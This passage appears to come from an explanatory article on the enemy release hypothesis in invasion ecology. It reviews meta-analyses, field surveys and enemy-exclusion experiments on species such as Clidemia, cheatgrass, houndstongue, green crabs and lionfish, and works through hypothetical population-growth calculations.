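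The largest synthesis, *How strong is enemy release?* (Zeng, Schembri and colleagues, 2023), is a preprint that had not yet passed peer review. It covers 691 measurements of enemy release in plants, animals and algae, on land and in water. In the 311 comparisons between ranges, species experienced on average 30% as much enemy pressure in their introduced range as at home. In the 380 comparisons within communities, introduced species experienced on average 57% as much enemy pressure as related natives. Release was stronger in molluscs and fish, and weaker in insects and algae.

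On the logarithmic scale, the community figure (−0.56) is less than half the biogeographical one (−1.20). The two would be about the same if introduced species suffered as much at home as native species do in the new range. Some of the gap may reflect propagule bias, which exaggerates losses between ranges. The species people study abroad may also be ones that enemies attack heavily at home.

### Surveys that use one method throughout

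Averages from the literature combine measurements that many teams made in different ways. A survey can avoid this by sending one person to both ranges. Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023), in *The great escape*, studied 16 herbaceous plants native to Europe and introduced to Australia, at five European sites from Madrid to Tartu and seven Australian sites from Brisbane to Hobart. They left out species that people were controlling with imported enemies, since that would undo the release they wanted to measure. Wherever possible, Zoe Xirocostas examined about ten leaves on at least 12 plants of each species and estimated the percentage of each leaf that herbivores had removed or damaged. For a sample that the team checked, her estimates were within 1% of digital measurements.

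Across 11,600 estimates, plants lost 6.55 times as much leaf at home in Europe as in Australia (95% interval about 3 to 14 times), which is a log ratio of 1.88 with the home range as the numerator. All 16 species had more damage in Europe, and the difference was significant for eight of them individually.

This is the clearest evidence that introduced plants suffer less herbivore damage than they do at home. The leaf counts may understate the difference, because a leaf that insects have eaten completely can't be counted. But the survey covered only one growing season and only leaves, not roots, seeds or disease. It also included no native Australian plants. If Australian herbivores did little damage to any soft-leaved plant that year, the 16 species might have had no advantage over their neighbours.

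Xirocostas and colleagues also tested whether release depended on the time since introduction, the size of the introduced range, the climate or the elevation, and found no such relationship. Xirocostas, Slavich and colleagues, in *In poor taste*, later found that leaf traits that affect palatability did not predict release either. ("Why escape helps some introduced species and not others" discusses other candidates.)

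Xu (2021), in *A global analysis of enemy release and its variation with latitude*, used published leaf-damage data on 1,098 plant species to test whether geography could explain the mixed results. Damage was commonly lower on introduced than on native species, and the difference did not change with latitude, but it was significant only for woody plants. By contrast, the Australian survey found a very large difference, and all 16 of its species were herbaceous. Differences in method between published studies may hide a real effect in herbs, or European herbs in Australia may be an unusually favourable case for enemy release.

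Neither work separates introduced plants that have spread from those that haven't. Ivison, van Kleunen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Non-Native, Non-Naturalised Plants Suffer Less Herbivory Than Native Plants* by using botanical gardens, which grow many foreign species that have never established themselves outside. They surveyed 2,752 species growing outdoors in 15 European gardens, from Bern to Trondheim, and divided the foreign ones into *naturalised* species, which have established themselves in the country around the garden, and non-naturalised ones. If light herbivory helps plants to naturalise, the naturalised species should suffer less than both the natives and the non-naturalised species.

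Ivison and colleagues found clearly less chewing damage on non-naturalised species than on natives, but only very weak evidence of a difference between naturalised species and natives. They conclude that naturalised plants perform well despite suffering about as much herbivory as natives. Lighter attack may have helped these plants earlier and then faded (see "How invaders gain new enemies over time"), or it may never have mattered to their spread.

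The evidence that the two foreign groups differ is weak. On a scale where zero means damage equal to the natives' and negative numbers mean less, the estimate was −0.18 for non-naturalised plants (95% interval −0.28 to −0.08) and −0.11 for naturalised plants (−0.25 to 0.03). When Ivison and colleagues compared the two groups directly, they found no clear difference. The data are therefore as consistent with a smaller release in naturalised plants as with none. They don't show the greater release in successful plants that claim 5 requires, though Ivison and colleagues cite three other studies that did find less damage on the more successful introduced plants.

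The garden data are limited because gardeners tend the plants and remove pests, most species were represented by one plant per garden, and surveyors didn't use the same scoring method in every garden. Ivison and colleagues accounted for the differences in scoring by analysing each garden separately before averaging. Four of the 15 gardens showed strong evidence of less damage on foreign plants than on natives, and none showed evidence of more.

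*No release for the wicked* (2016) reports a more controlled comparison, in which researchers planted 61 species in common gardens and recorded damage over three years. Enemy release changed over time and was not associated with how invasive a plant was.

### Why the answer depends on what researchers count

Zeng and colleagues found strong release when researchers had measured enemy diversity, intermediate release when they had measured damage, and no significant difference when they had measured the host's fitness, meaning how well it survives and reproduces. A hypothetical shrub shows how all three results can be true. At home, ten species of leaf-eating insect feed on it, with ten insects of each species, or 100 in all. Abroad, only three species eat it, but with less competition each reaches a population of 30. The number of enemy species is 30% of the home level (a log ratio of −1.20),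 but the number of insects is 90% (−0.11). If every insect eats the same amount, damage falls by only a tenth, and a shrub that easily regrows lost leaves may produce as many seeds as it does at home.

This kind of competition is plausible because, as Meijer and colleagues point out, a new plant is relatively free of other insects, which makes it attractive even to a specialist that can switch to it. Something similar can happen with parasites. In a study of aquatic invertebrates described by Colautti and colleagues, introduced populations had fewer parasite species than native ones, but the average share of infected animals was more than twice as high.

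The weak result for fitness may mean that losing enemies does little for most introduced species. Or fitness may be a poor measure of enemy release, because it also responds to everything else that differs between two places or two species. A plant abroad may have escaped its caterpillars but landed in drier soil, and both affect its seed production. To separate these causes, researchers have to remove the enemies and measure what changes, as described in "Does lighter attack make populations grow?".

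The choice of measure may also exaggerate the difference between the two comparisons. In the collection that Jeschke and colleagues sorted, 21 of the 30 comparisons between ranges measured infestation (whether enemies were present on the host) and only nine measured damage, while comparisons with native species were split 23 to 22. So the comparison between ranges, which gives the stronger support, also relies more on infestation, the measure that gives the stronger support. The algorithm in the machine-learning paper nevertheless selected the type of comparison as the better predictor of whether a study supported the hypothesis, and left out the kind of measure. Zeng and colleagues instead estimated how large the difference was, so the two results don't conflict directly.

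Prior, Powell and colleagues (2014) argue, as Heger does, that most studies test only one part of the hypothesis. In *Insights from community ecology into the role of enemy release*, they add that rigorous evidence is lacking for most species and ecosystems.

### Unpublished results and scattered ones

Every synthesis depends on what researchers chose to study and what editors chose to publish, and those choices can create a false result. Suppose that enemies attack introduced and native plants equally, and that 100 small teams each measure the log ratio of attack on introduced plants to attack on natives, with a standard error of 0.4. By chance alone, about five teams will find a statistically significant difference, meaning a log ratio more than 0.78 from zero in either direction. Two or three of those will report that introduced plants suffer less than 46% of the attack that natives do.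 If journals publish only those studies, readers will see independent teams all reporting strong release where there is none.

A large study with a standard error of 0.1 needs a difference of only 0.20 to be significant, so its significant results tend to exaggerate the true difference less. Large effects in small studies and small effects in large ones are therefore a warning sign of bias. The community studies in the 2004 review fit this pattern, since four of the six single-pair studies supported enemy release and none of the seven others did. Colautti and colleagues suggested two possible causes, that researchers look where they already expect an effect and that studies finding no effect are harder to publish.

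Support for the hypothesis also fell over time, as it did for the other five invasion hypotheses that Jeschke and colleagues reviewed. One possible explanation is that early studies picked the most striking cases and later ones covered more ordinary species. Enemy release was still among the three best-supported of the six.

Surveys such as those in Australia and the botanical gardens are less prone to this problem because their results include every species measured, whatever the result. The choice of species can still bias them. The 16 plants in the Australian survey all had to be widespread there, which excluded any that Australian enemies had wiped out or kept rare.

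Publication bias can't explain the wide scatter of the results, since contrary findings do get published. Enemy pressure was higher on the introduced population in 36% of the contrasts that Zeng and colleagues compiled. Combining their two averages gives a mean log ratio of about −0.85. If the log ratios followed a bell curve with that mean, having 36% of them above zero would require a standard deviation of about 2.4. Enemy pressure on the introduced population would then be between 4% and about four and a half times that on the comparison population in two-thirds of the contrasts. This calculation is rough, because part of the spread is measurement error in small samples and the real distribution may be lopsided, but it suggests that differences between studies are larger than the average effect.

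Such differences could have several causes. *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities*, a short post about the 2021 study of the same name, suggests that studies often cover too few of a community's plants and enemies and ignore the herbivores that move between plants. Meijer and colleagues hoped to reduce the scatter by studying only plants and insects, and thought they had to some extent. But their eight usable datasets on leaf damage in communities still ranged from 2.3 standard deviations more damage on introduced plants to 10.3 more on natives. The 10.3 figure came from only two native and four introduced species, and dividing by a standard deviation can greatly inflate a difference when a few species happen to be alike.

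The average is therefore a weak guide for a newly arrived species. In more than a third of the contrasts that Zeng and colleagues collected, enemies did not put less pressure on the introduced species than on the comparison population.

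## Does lighter attack make populations grow?

A species can suffer less from its enemies after a move without becoming more common. Claim 1 is that enemies limit the species' population in its native range, and claim 4 is that lighter attack abroad raises its population growth. Most of the surveys above counted enemies or measured damage. Zeng and colleagues found no significant release in the studies that measured survival and reproduction. Experiments that remove enemies test both claims more directly, but ecologists have done few of them in both ranges, nearly all on land plants.

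### Why damage is not demography

The *population growth rate*, written λ (lambda), is the number of individuals next year divided by the number this year. A population with a λ of 1.2 grows by a fifth each year, one with 0.8 shrinks by a fifth, and one with 1 stays the same size. Enemies limit a species if they lower its λ while it is spreading or lower the population size at which it levels off.

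A hypothetical meadow plant sets 100 seeds and dies each autumn. Where there is plenty of room, two of every 100 seeds grow into adult plants, so the population doubles each year (λ = 2). If beetles eat 40% of the seeds, 60 are left and λ falls to 1.2. If they eat 60%, λ falls to 0.8 and the plant eventually disappears from the meadow.

Now suppose that the seedlings survive only on molehills, and that the meadow has 500 molehills with room for one plant each. Starting from ten plants, the population fills the molehills in six years without beetles and in 22 years with beetles that eat 40% of the seeds. After that, the beetles don't affect the number of plants. The 500 plants leave 50,000 seeds without beetles and 30,000 with them, and either is more than enough to fill the molehills, so λ is 1 in both cases. An ecologist who sprayed a few plants in the full meadow with insecticide would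 record a large gain in seeds per plant, even though spraying the whole meadow would not increase the number of plants.

Losing the beetles would therefore help this plant spread quickly through a new country, but it would not explain why the plant grows more densely there than at home. Halpern and Underwood (2006) describe experiments and analyses that measure more clearly how enemies affect a plant population's growth rate and its *carrying capacity*, the number at which the population levels off.

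For plants that live for years, it matters a great deal which life stage an enemy attacks. Ecologists work out the effect with a *matrix model*, a table of the rates at which plants at each stage survive, mature and produce young. For example, a population might have 100 adult shrubs and 200 young ones. Each year 90% of the adults survive, and each adult adds one young plant. Of the young plants, 5% mature, half stay young and the rest die. The next year there are again 100 adults (90 + 10) and 200 young plants (100 + 100), so λ is 1.

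If the shrub loses an insect that eats its seeds, and each adult then adds 35% more young plants, λ rises only to about 1.03. If it instead loses a fungus that kills adults, and adult survival rises from 90% to 95%, λ rises to about 1.04. The five-point rise in adult survival, which a survey could easily miss, therefore increases this population's growth more than the 35% rise in young plants does. For this reason, Williams, Auge and Maron (2010) object in *Testing Hypotheses for Exotic Plant Success* that researchers often test explanations of invasion by measuring how individuals perform, such as seedling survival or adult growth, although the explanations are about abundance.

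### Removing enemies in both ranges

The strongest design protects some individuals from their enemies and leaves others exposed, in both the native and introduced ranges at the same time. If enemy release is occurring, protection should help a lot in the native range and little or not at all in the introduced range. Researchers need results from both ranges. If protecting plants only in the introduced range brings no gain, the enemies there may be harmless, but the old enemies may have been harmless too. A large gain from protecting plants only in the native range is evidence for claim 1, but it doesn't show what changed in the move. Comparing protected with exposed plants within each range also removes much of the problem that the two ranges differ in climate and soil.

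Colautti and colleagues found only four biogeographical studies that had used enemy exclusion in this way. Two fully supported the hypothesis. In both, removing soil microbes helped the plants more in soil from the native range than in soil from the introduced range. But sterilising soil also kills microbes that help plants, so a larger gain in native soil could mean more harmful microbes there or more helpful ones in the introduced range. In a third experiment, an introduced population of European beachgrass had fewer harmful root worms, but sterilising the soil did not improve germination, survival or growth.

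The fourth was on *Clidemia hirta*, a tropical shrub that invades forest in Hawaii but does not grow in the forest understorey in its native Central and South America. According to Stratton (2010), in *Case Studies in Ecology and Evolution*, it covered less than 100 hectares of Oahu in 1950, about 38,000 in the 1970s and 100,000 in the 1990s. Between 1950 and the 1970s, its area must have grown by at least a fifth a year on average.

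DeWalt, Denslow and Ickes (2004), in *Natural-enemy release facilitates habitat expansion of the invasive tropical shrub Clidemia hirta*, planted the shrub in forest understorey and in open ground in both Costa Rica and Hawaii. They sprayed the plants with insecticide, fungicide, both, or only water. In the Costa Rican understorey, survival rose by 12% with insecticide, 19% with fungicide and 41% with both. None of the sprays changed survival in the open in Costa Rica, or in either habitat in Hawaii.

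The two sprays together had an effect of 1.41, somewhat more than the 1.33 expected from multiplying their separate effects (1.12 × 1.19). Fungi may have killed some of the plants that insecticide had saved from insects, and insects some of those that fungicide had saved from fungi, but the difference could also be due to chance.

The experiment also shows that damage does not always reduce survival. Plants sprayed only with water were missing five times as much leaf area in Costa Rica as in Hawaii, and the loss was the same in forest as in the open. Yet protection from enemies improved survival only in the shade, probably because a shaded plant has too little light to replace what it loses. Fungicide did speed up the growth of surviving plants in both Costa Rican habitats, so fungi slowed growth in the open even though they did not reduce survival there.

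For *Clidemia*, then, release explains a change in where the shrub can live. It explains much less about the shrub's success on open ground in Hawaii, because enemies were not killing it on open ground at home. Survival of planted shrubs is also not the same as the population growth rate, λ. In a doctoral thesis on the shrub, DeWalt (2003) combined the spraying experiment with three years of records from two Hawaiian populations and concluded that imported enemies could reduce λ. *Population dynamics and potential for biological control of an exotic invasive shrub* describes matrix models, built from 2,906 plants in two Hawaiian rainforest stands, that DeWalt used to predict the effect of hypothetical enemies. Nobody can check these forecasts against a population in the shrub's native forest, because there is none.

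DeWalt's thesis also suggests that this was regulatory release, meaning that the Hawaiian plants did better because natural enemies were not killing them, not because they had evolved to be more vigorous. When DeWalt grew Costa Rican and Hawaiian plants side by side, they differed little in growth or in how they divided their resources.

### Rodents and cheatgrass

*Clidemia* lost insects and fungi, some of them probably specialists. Generalists are a harder test of the hypothesis, because a plant is likely to meet some wherever it lands. Cheatgrass, an annual grass from Eurasia and northern Africa, is much more abundant in North America than at home, and rodents eat its seeds in both regions.

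*Enemy release from the effects of generalist granivores can facilitate Bromus tectorum* reports an experiment at four sites in Iran and five in the Great Basin. At seven stations per site, the team buried 100 cheatgrass seeds in a wire cage that kept rodents out and another 100 in a cage with a hole that let them in. In a third cage without added seeds, very few plants came up from seeds already in the ground. The team counted the plants after a year.

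| Region | Plants per 100 seeds, rodents kept out | Plants per 100 seeds, rodents let in |
|---|---|---|
| Iran (native range) | 25.6 | 10.4 |
| Great Basin (introduced range) | 11.2 | 11.0 |

Rodents reduced the number of cheatgrass plants by 59% in Iran, where the grass is native, and had no detectable effect in the Great Basin, where it is invasive. Enemy release predicts this pattern, but researchers had not previously tested it for generalist enemies using cages in both ranges. Earlier work had found that cheatgrass population growth depends strongly on how many seedlings establish, so rodents probably lower the population growth rate (λ) in Iran, but the team did not measure it.

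However, where rodents could get in, as they can in the wild, about as many plants came up in Iran as in the Great Basin. Something other than rodents more than halved establishment in the Great Basin. The team had collected the American seeds in 2010 and the Iranian ones in 2014, the year of sowing, and older seeds may germinate less well. A fungus that kills many cheatgrass seeds in the Great Basin but is extremely uncommon in Eurasia could also be responsible. If the cause is seed age, the American figures are too low both with and without rodents, and cheatgrass did benefit from escaping the rodents. If the cause is the fungus, its damage roughly cancelled that benefit.

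A second test helps explain why the rodents had no effect. The team put out trays holding three grams of seed from cheatgrass or from one of three local native grasses. In the Great Basin, rodents took 1.3 grams of cheatgrass and between 2.3 and 2.9 grams of each native grass. Rodents in Iran and Uzbekistan showed no such general dislike of cheatgrass. American rodents may not know how to handle an unfamiliar seed, or its stiff bristles or poor food value may put them off.

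The American rodents removed more than twice as much seed per tray as the Asian ones, and more cheatgrass seed too (1.3 grams against 0.7 in Iran), so they were not scarce or short of appetite. So the amount of seed rodents took from trays was a poor guide to how many plants came up in cages, although a dish full of seed and a scatter of buried seeds may not be comparable. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, across about 80,000 square kilometres of the Great Basin, rodents reduced the establishment of several native grasses by more than 80% each but did not affect cheatgrass. Rodents may therefore help cheatgrass mainly by removing its competitors.

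### Houndstongue and the size of the gain

Williams and colleagues estimated how much enemies change the population growth rate, λ, of houndstongue, a European plant that reached North America in the mid-19th century in contaminated animal feed. Their surveys found about 11 adult plants per square metre in Montana and fewer than three in Germany and Hungary.

At sites in both ranges, Williams and colleagues treated some plants with insecticide every three weeks through the growing season and gave the others only water. In Germany, the treated plants grew larger and set 35% more seeds. In Montana, the insecticide reduced leaf damage but did not change plant size or seed number. A likely reason for the difference is a weevil whose larvae bore into the root, which infested 83% of the untreated plants in Germany and does not live in the United States.

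On this evidence, houndstongue would count as a case of enemy release in most tests. Williams and colleagues also followed marked plants at three sites in each range and put their survival, growth and seed output into a population model. A 35% increase in seed output raised the population growth rate, λ, in Germany by only 0.054. Adding the European insects to the Montana populations, with a 30% loss of seeds, would lower λ there by 0.034.

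Part of the reason is that houndstongue reproduces slowly. It flowers in its second year or later and usually dies afterwards. If every plant took three years from seed to seed, 35% more seeds would mean 35% more plants every three years, which is only about 10% more each year. Removing the insects also did not reduce deaths in either range.

Disturbed soil made a larger difference. The team cleared small plots to imitate the digging of rabbits, moles, gophers and cattle, and sowed 80 seeds in each. Clearing raised λ considerably in Montana and lowered it slightly in Germany. Animals disturbed about the same share of the ground in both places, 11% and 12%, but other plants filled the German gaps within about a year, while the Montana gaps stayed open longer. Very few houndstongue seedlings in Montana survived outside the gaps.

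A gain in λ of 0.05 can matter. A population with a λ of 1.054 instead of 1 would quadruple in 27 years, and houndstongue has been in North America for more than 150. But the team's estimates of λ were on average below 1 in both ranges, so an extra 0.05 would have slowed a decline rather than caused growth. These estimates are uncertain because they cover only three sites per range and three yearly transitions, and the populations had not reached the steady state that the model assumes. Williams and colleagues trust the comparison between treatments more than any single value of λ. Based on that comparison, escape from insects may have helped houndstongue, but it is unlikely to explain most of its higher density.

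Twelve years after the *Clidemia* experiment, DeWalt (2016) concluded in a review talk, *What do we know about the role of enemy release*, that data for a critical test of the hypothesis were still greatly lacking and that evidence was mounting against enemy release as the explanation for many plant invasions.

### Crabs, lionfish and what a correlation can show

Researchers can't easily rid a bay's crabs of parasites, so the evidence on animals comes mostly from comparing populations. Torchin, Lafferty and Kuris (2001), in *Release from parasites as natural enemies*, compared populations of the European green crab around the world. Some of this crab's parasites are *castrators*, which stop an infected animal from reproducing while it continues to live and eat.

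Within Europe, crabs were smaller and their total biomass was lower where castrators were more common. The introduced populations had far fewer parasites, larger crabs and more biomass. Torchin and colleagues also counted missing limbs as a sign of attacks by predators. Limb loss was not significantly lower in the introduced populations, which makes escape from predators a less likely explanation for the larger crabs. Limb loss is an imperfect measure, though, because it misses the crabs that predators killed.

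The comparison within Europe is more informative than the one between ranges. Introduced populations also differ from European ones in their competitors, food and water temperature, any of which could make crabs larger. The link between parasites and crab size also appears among native populations, so the explanation doesn't rest entirely on comparing ranges. It still isn't clear what causes the link. Parasitic castrators might stunt crabs, small crabs might catch them more easily, or warm shallow bays might suit the parasites but not the crabs.

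Castrating some crabs also may not shrink the population. Green crab larvae drift in the sea, so a bay full of infected adults can still receive young from elsewhere. If the number of adults depends on shelter and food, like the plants on the molehills, losing some larvae might not matter. Torchin and colleagues wrote only that escape from parasites "may partly explain" the crab's success. Three years later, Torchin and Mitchell (2004) went further, concluding that release from parasites, along with other factors, helps explain why invaders perform better and potentially accounts for much of the damage they do. Colautti and colleagues objected that authors had often accepted the hypothesis uncritically whenever an invader looked bigger or more fertile and its known enemies were absent.

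Tuttle, Sikkel and colleagues (2016), in *Parasite-mediated enemy release and low biotic resistance may facilitate invasion*, collected red lionfish in their native Pacific and in the Atlantic, where they are invasive. They found parasites on 71% of the fish near Guam and 97% in the Philippines, but on only 43% in the Bahamas and 26% in the Cayman Islands. Unlike most researchers, they also examined other fish species in both oceans. Lionfish were about as likely to have parasites as other predatory fish on the same reefs in the Pacific, but much less likely than most local fish in the Atlantic. Lionfish are therefore not simply poor hosts for parasites in general.

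The evidence is less clear for the number of parasites on each fish. Lionfish in the Philippines had about five times as many as those near Guam or in the Bahamas, so the native lionfish near Guam had about as few parasites as the invaders. Atlantic lionfish are larger, grow faster and are more abundant than Pacific ones. Enemy release could explain this, but so could richer food or prey that fail to recognise a new predator. Tuttle and colleagues say parasite loss may contribute, especially if later work shows that the fish put the energy they save into growth or reproduction.

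Correlations like these can be consistent with enemy release or count against it, for instance if the most heavily infected native populations were the densest. Only an experiment that removes or adds parasites can show how much of an invader's abundance depends on their absence.

### How much enemies matter at home

The case studies cover a handful of species, which ecologists chose partly because they were notorious. Prior and colleagues tested claim 1 more broadly with a meta-analysis of how strongly enemies affect species in their native ranges, whether or not those species have invaded anywhere. Enemies had stronger effects in water than on land. The effects were strong for marine organisms and freshwater plants and particularly weak for land plants.

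Most of the experiments in both ranges have been on land plants, where release should be weakest, so a small gain for houndstongue is weak evidence of how much a crab or a waterweed might gain. Zeng and colleagues found stronger release in molluscs and fish, which fits this expectation, but weak release in algae, which does not.

Herbivores do have some effect on land plants. Williams and colleagues cite a review by Maron and Crone, in which herbivores other than seed-eaters lowered the population growth rate, λ, of native plants by an average of 0.11. With a λ of 1.11 instead of 1, a population would nearly triple in ten years if it had room. But the standard error was 0.14, larger than the average, so the typical effect could be close to zero while a few plants suffer heavily. The invaders might come mostly from those few. Biological control is another test of claim 1, because if an imported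 enemy brings an invader under control, enemies can limit that invader (see "Biological control: bringing the old enemies back").

Parker and colleagues reviewed 63 field studies in introduced ranges in which researchers had excluded herbivores, and found that native herbivores suppress introduced plants while introduced herbivores help them. The suppression supports the general idea behind claim 4, that herbivores can affect how abundant a plant is. But it counts against claim 3, because local enemies at least partly replaced the lost ones. A fence that keeps out all large animals removes native and introduced herbivores together, so its overall effect depends on which were more common.

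Like the fenbush spraying, these experiments are all too short to detect compensatory release, so weak effects of enemies at home don't rule it out (see "Do invaders evolve less defence and more growth?").

### Can invaders simply tolerate the damage?

Several surveys in the previous section found about as much damage on introduced plants as on natives. Defenders of enemy release can reply that equal damage need not mean equal harm, because plants differ in *tolerance*, the ability to keep growing and reproducing after losing tissue. If an invader and a native each lose 10% of their leaves, but this cuts the invader's seed output by 5% and the native's by 20%, enemies are giving the invader an advantage even though a survey of leaves shows no difference.

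This kind of tolerance could well explain why some introduced plants thrive. The 2021 study of shared herbivores attributes the dominance of introduced plants to rapid growth, which can replace lost leaves. But if the invader was just as tolerant in its native range, tolerance can't explain why it is more abundant in its new one, just as tough leaves couldn't in the earlier example.

The reply also weakens claim 4. The better a plant tolerates damage, the less it gains when the damage stops, so an invader that herbivores barely harm cannot owe its success to losing them. Enemy release can explain that success only if the plant tolerates damage better in the introduced range than at home, or if enemies do harm that leaf surveys don't record.

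Houndstongue had about the same leaf damage in Montana and Germany, but insects reduced its growth and seed output only in Germany. This could mean that the plant tolerates damage better in Montana. However, the German plants also had weevils in their roots, which a survey of leaves would miss. Leaf damage may do houndstongue little harm on either continent, and if so, the difference comes from the weevil's absence in Montana, which is ordinary enemy release. A test of the two explanations would need to remove the same amount of leaf from plants from both ranges, under the same conditions and without weevils, and compare how they recover.

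The same plant can also tolerate damage better in some conditions than in others. In Costa Rica, *Clidemia* lost the same share of its leaves in forest and in sun, but protection from enemies improved survival only in the forest. In a brighter or more fertile place, an introduced plant may withstand enemies that would have kept it out of its old habitat, but in deep shade it may depend on their absence.

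## Why escape helps some introduced species and not others

Claim 5 is that lighter attack by natural enemies explains why some introduced species became invasive while others did not. *Clidemia*, cheatgrass and houndstongue can't show whether this is true, because all three became invasive.

Colautti and colleagues point out that harmless introduced species lose enemies too. Suppose a country has 100 introduced plants, 95 of which have lost more than half their enemies, and ten of those 95 become invasive. The other 85 are harmless, so knowing that a plant has lost more than half its enemies raises the chance that it is invasive only from 10% to 10.5%. A botanist who studies only the ten invasive plants will miss this, because all ten have lost enemies, and might conclude that the loss caused the invasions.

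### Comparing invaders with harmless newcomers

A test of claim 5 has to compare the ten invaders with the 90 other plants. Few studies do, and the results so far are mixed. The botanical garden survey found no clear difference between naturalised and non-naturalised plants, and *No release for the wicked* found no link between release and invasiveness. By contrast, Mitchell and Power found that plants that had lost more pathogens were more widely listed as damaging weeds. *Biotic interactions and plant invasions* (Mitchell, Agrawal and colleagues, 2006) cites two North American studies in which introduced plants were less often reported as invasive if they had gained more new pathogens or suffered more from herbivores.

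Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign of biotic resistance. If they are right, two plants can lose the same number of enemies from their native range and still fare differently, because local enemies attack one and ignore the other.

A species can also come under more attack as it spreads. A plant that spreads across a continent meets more insects and fungi than one confined to a single valley, so it may lose its early advantage. *No release for the wicked* raises this possibility. A survey a century after the invaders arrived could then find as much damage on them as on harmless species, even if light attack had helped them at the start.

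The number of plants that people brought in also matters. *Propagule pressure* (Colautti, Grigorovich and MacIsaac, 2006) argues that uneven introduction effort can confound many patterns in invasion research, including release from enemies. A garden shrub that nurseries have sold for 150 years is more likely to become invasive than one that escaped once from a botanical garden. It is also more likely to have brought its old enemies, since each shipment could have carried them. A researcher who ignored this could find more enemies on invasive plants than on other introduced plants and miss a real benefit of losing enemies.

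Comparing populations of one introduced species that differ in density avoids some of these problems. If release matters, the densest populations should suffer least from enemies. Colautti and colleagues cite an experiment on spotted knapweed in which the effect of sterilising the soil ranged from a 24% fall in plant weight in one population to a 900% rise in another. Nobody had checked whether the effect was related to the density of the knapweed.

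### Organisms in the soil

The broadest comparison of invasive and non-invasive introduced plants concerns their response to soil organisms. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Invaders responded more positively to soil biota than native or noninvasive introduced*, combined 29 studies that grew plants in both live and sterilised soil, which gave 396 effect sizes for 103 species. The effect size is the log response ratio, the logarithm of growth in live soil divided by growth in sterilised soil, so a positive number means that a plant grows better with soil organisms.

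| Plants | Species | Average log ratio | 95% interval | Growth in live soil compared with sterile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive | 15 | 0.29 | −0.01 to 0.60 | 34% more |
| Native | 76 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 8% more |
| Introduced, not invasive | 13 | −0.04 | −0.26 to 0.17 | 4% less |

(The species add up to 104 because Canada goldenrod is native in two of the studies and invasive in a third.)

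In a model that accounted for how closely related the plants were, the effect among invaders was 3.2 times that among natives and significantly higher than that among non-invasive introduced plants, as claim 5 requires. But the invaders' average is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and the comparison between the two introduced groups is based on only 28 species.

The effect also depends on which species grew in the soil before, and each experiment used soil that had held a single known species. In soil from their own species, invaders grew 64% more than in sterile soil and non-invasive plants grew 16% less, and the intervals around these estimates don't overlap. In soil from native plants, invaders grew about 12% less than in sterile soil and non-invasive plants 20% less, with widely overlapping intervals. The invaders' clear advantage is therefore in soil where they already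 grow. This could help explain how a patch thickens and persists, but it explains much less about how the plant first establishes among natives.

As in the earlier soil experiments, sterilising kills helpful organisms along with pathogens, so the results can't show which of the two changed. For example, a seedling might grow to 10 grams in sterile soil. In live soil from its native range, pathogens reduce its growth by 4 grams and helpful root fungi add 2, so it reaches 8 grams. In live soil from the introduced range, it reaches 11 grams. This could be enemy release, with pathogens removing only 1 gram while fungi still add 2, or it could be the effect of better fungi that add 5 grams while pathogens still remove 4.

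Enemies can only reduce growth, so a soil with neither enemies nor helpers would give a log ratio of zero. If the invaders' figure of 0.29 is real, helpers must account for some of it. Liu and colleagues accept that their results fit a combination of escape from enemies and benefits from helpers. But they argue that helpers alone are unlikely to explain why plants did better in soil from more recently introduced species, or why invaders did better in soil from distant relatives.

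Introduced plants also lose mutualists, organisms that benefit their partners, such as pollinators and root fungi. In *Advancing the missed mutualist hypothesis*, a meta-analysis, Moles, Dalrymple and colleagues (2022) found that plants interact with 1.9 times more mutualist species in their native range than in their introduced range. A plant that loses both its pathogens and its pollinators may be no better off, which is one reason an introduced species might remain harmless.

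Even when an introduced plant escapes its soil pathogens, other factors may contribute more to its success. In an experiment on black cherry that Colautti and colleagues describe, soil pathogens harmed seedlings in the native range but not in the introduced range, as enemy release predicts. But seedlings grew more than twice as well in soil from the introduced range, sterilised or not, so another property of the soil, probably physical or chemical, also had a large effect.

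Not all introduced plants escape their root enemies. In *Invasive plants and their escape from root herbivory*, Van der Putten, Yeates and colleagues surveyed the tiny worms that feed on the roots of European beachgrass, which people took to places including Tasmania and New Zealand. Mitchell and colleagues cite this work both as an exception to the rule that introduced plants meet fewer enemy species and as evidence that invaders escape specialists more completely than generalists.

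### Three factors multiplied together

Brian and Catford predict when escape should help by multiplying enemy impact, enemy diversity and host adaptation. If any of these is close to zero, the predicted benefit is small. The three hypothetical plants below each have ten enemies at home and a stable population there (λ = 1). Impact is the average amount by which each lost enemy lowered λ, and diversity is the number of enemy species lost. Adaptation is 1 if the plant keeps the whole gain in its new surroundings and 0 if it keeps none.

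| Plant | Enemy species lost | Average impact on λ of each | Adaptation | Gain in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.009 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 9 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.014 |

Plant A leaves nearly all its enemies behind, but they barely harmed it, and after ten years its population is only 9% larger. Plant B loses two enemies that did serious harm, and its population grows sixfold in the same time. Plant C loses nine moderately important enemies, but its few founders carried little genetic diversity, and resident diseases cancel almost all the benefit. Ranking the plants by the number of enemies lost would put A and C far above B.

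The average impact must include only the enemies a plant lost. If one weevil lowers the plant's population growth rate, λ, by 0.2 and nine fungi lower it by 0.001 each, the average over all ten is about 0.02. If the plant escapes only the fungi, multiplying that average by nine gives a gain of 0.19, but the true gain is 0.009. Colautti and colleagues suggest that release may work like a lottery, in which a few enemies with large effects decide the outcome.

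Mitchell and colleagues avoid the averaging by adding up the enemies one at a time. For small changes, the difference in λ between the two ranges is roughly

Δλ ≈ Σ (Δ*E* × *s*) + the same sum for mutualists, competitors and physical conditions

where Δ*E* is the change in the number of one kind of enemy and *s* is the effect on λ of one more of them. If a shrub had 40 weevils at home and none abroad, and each weevil lowered λ by 0.005, their absence adds −40 × −0.005 = 0.2. If the move also halves its pollinators from 20 to ten, and each was worth 0.01, the shrub loses 0.1 again. The net gain is half what a study of weevils alone would predict.

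The terms can also affect each other. Insects that chew flowers make them less attractive to pollinators, so a plant that escapes these insects may benefit from both less damage and more pollinator visits. A generalist herbivore that is scarce in the new range also does less damage to the invader's competitors. If it used to harm them more than it harmed the invader, its scarcity helps them more.

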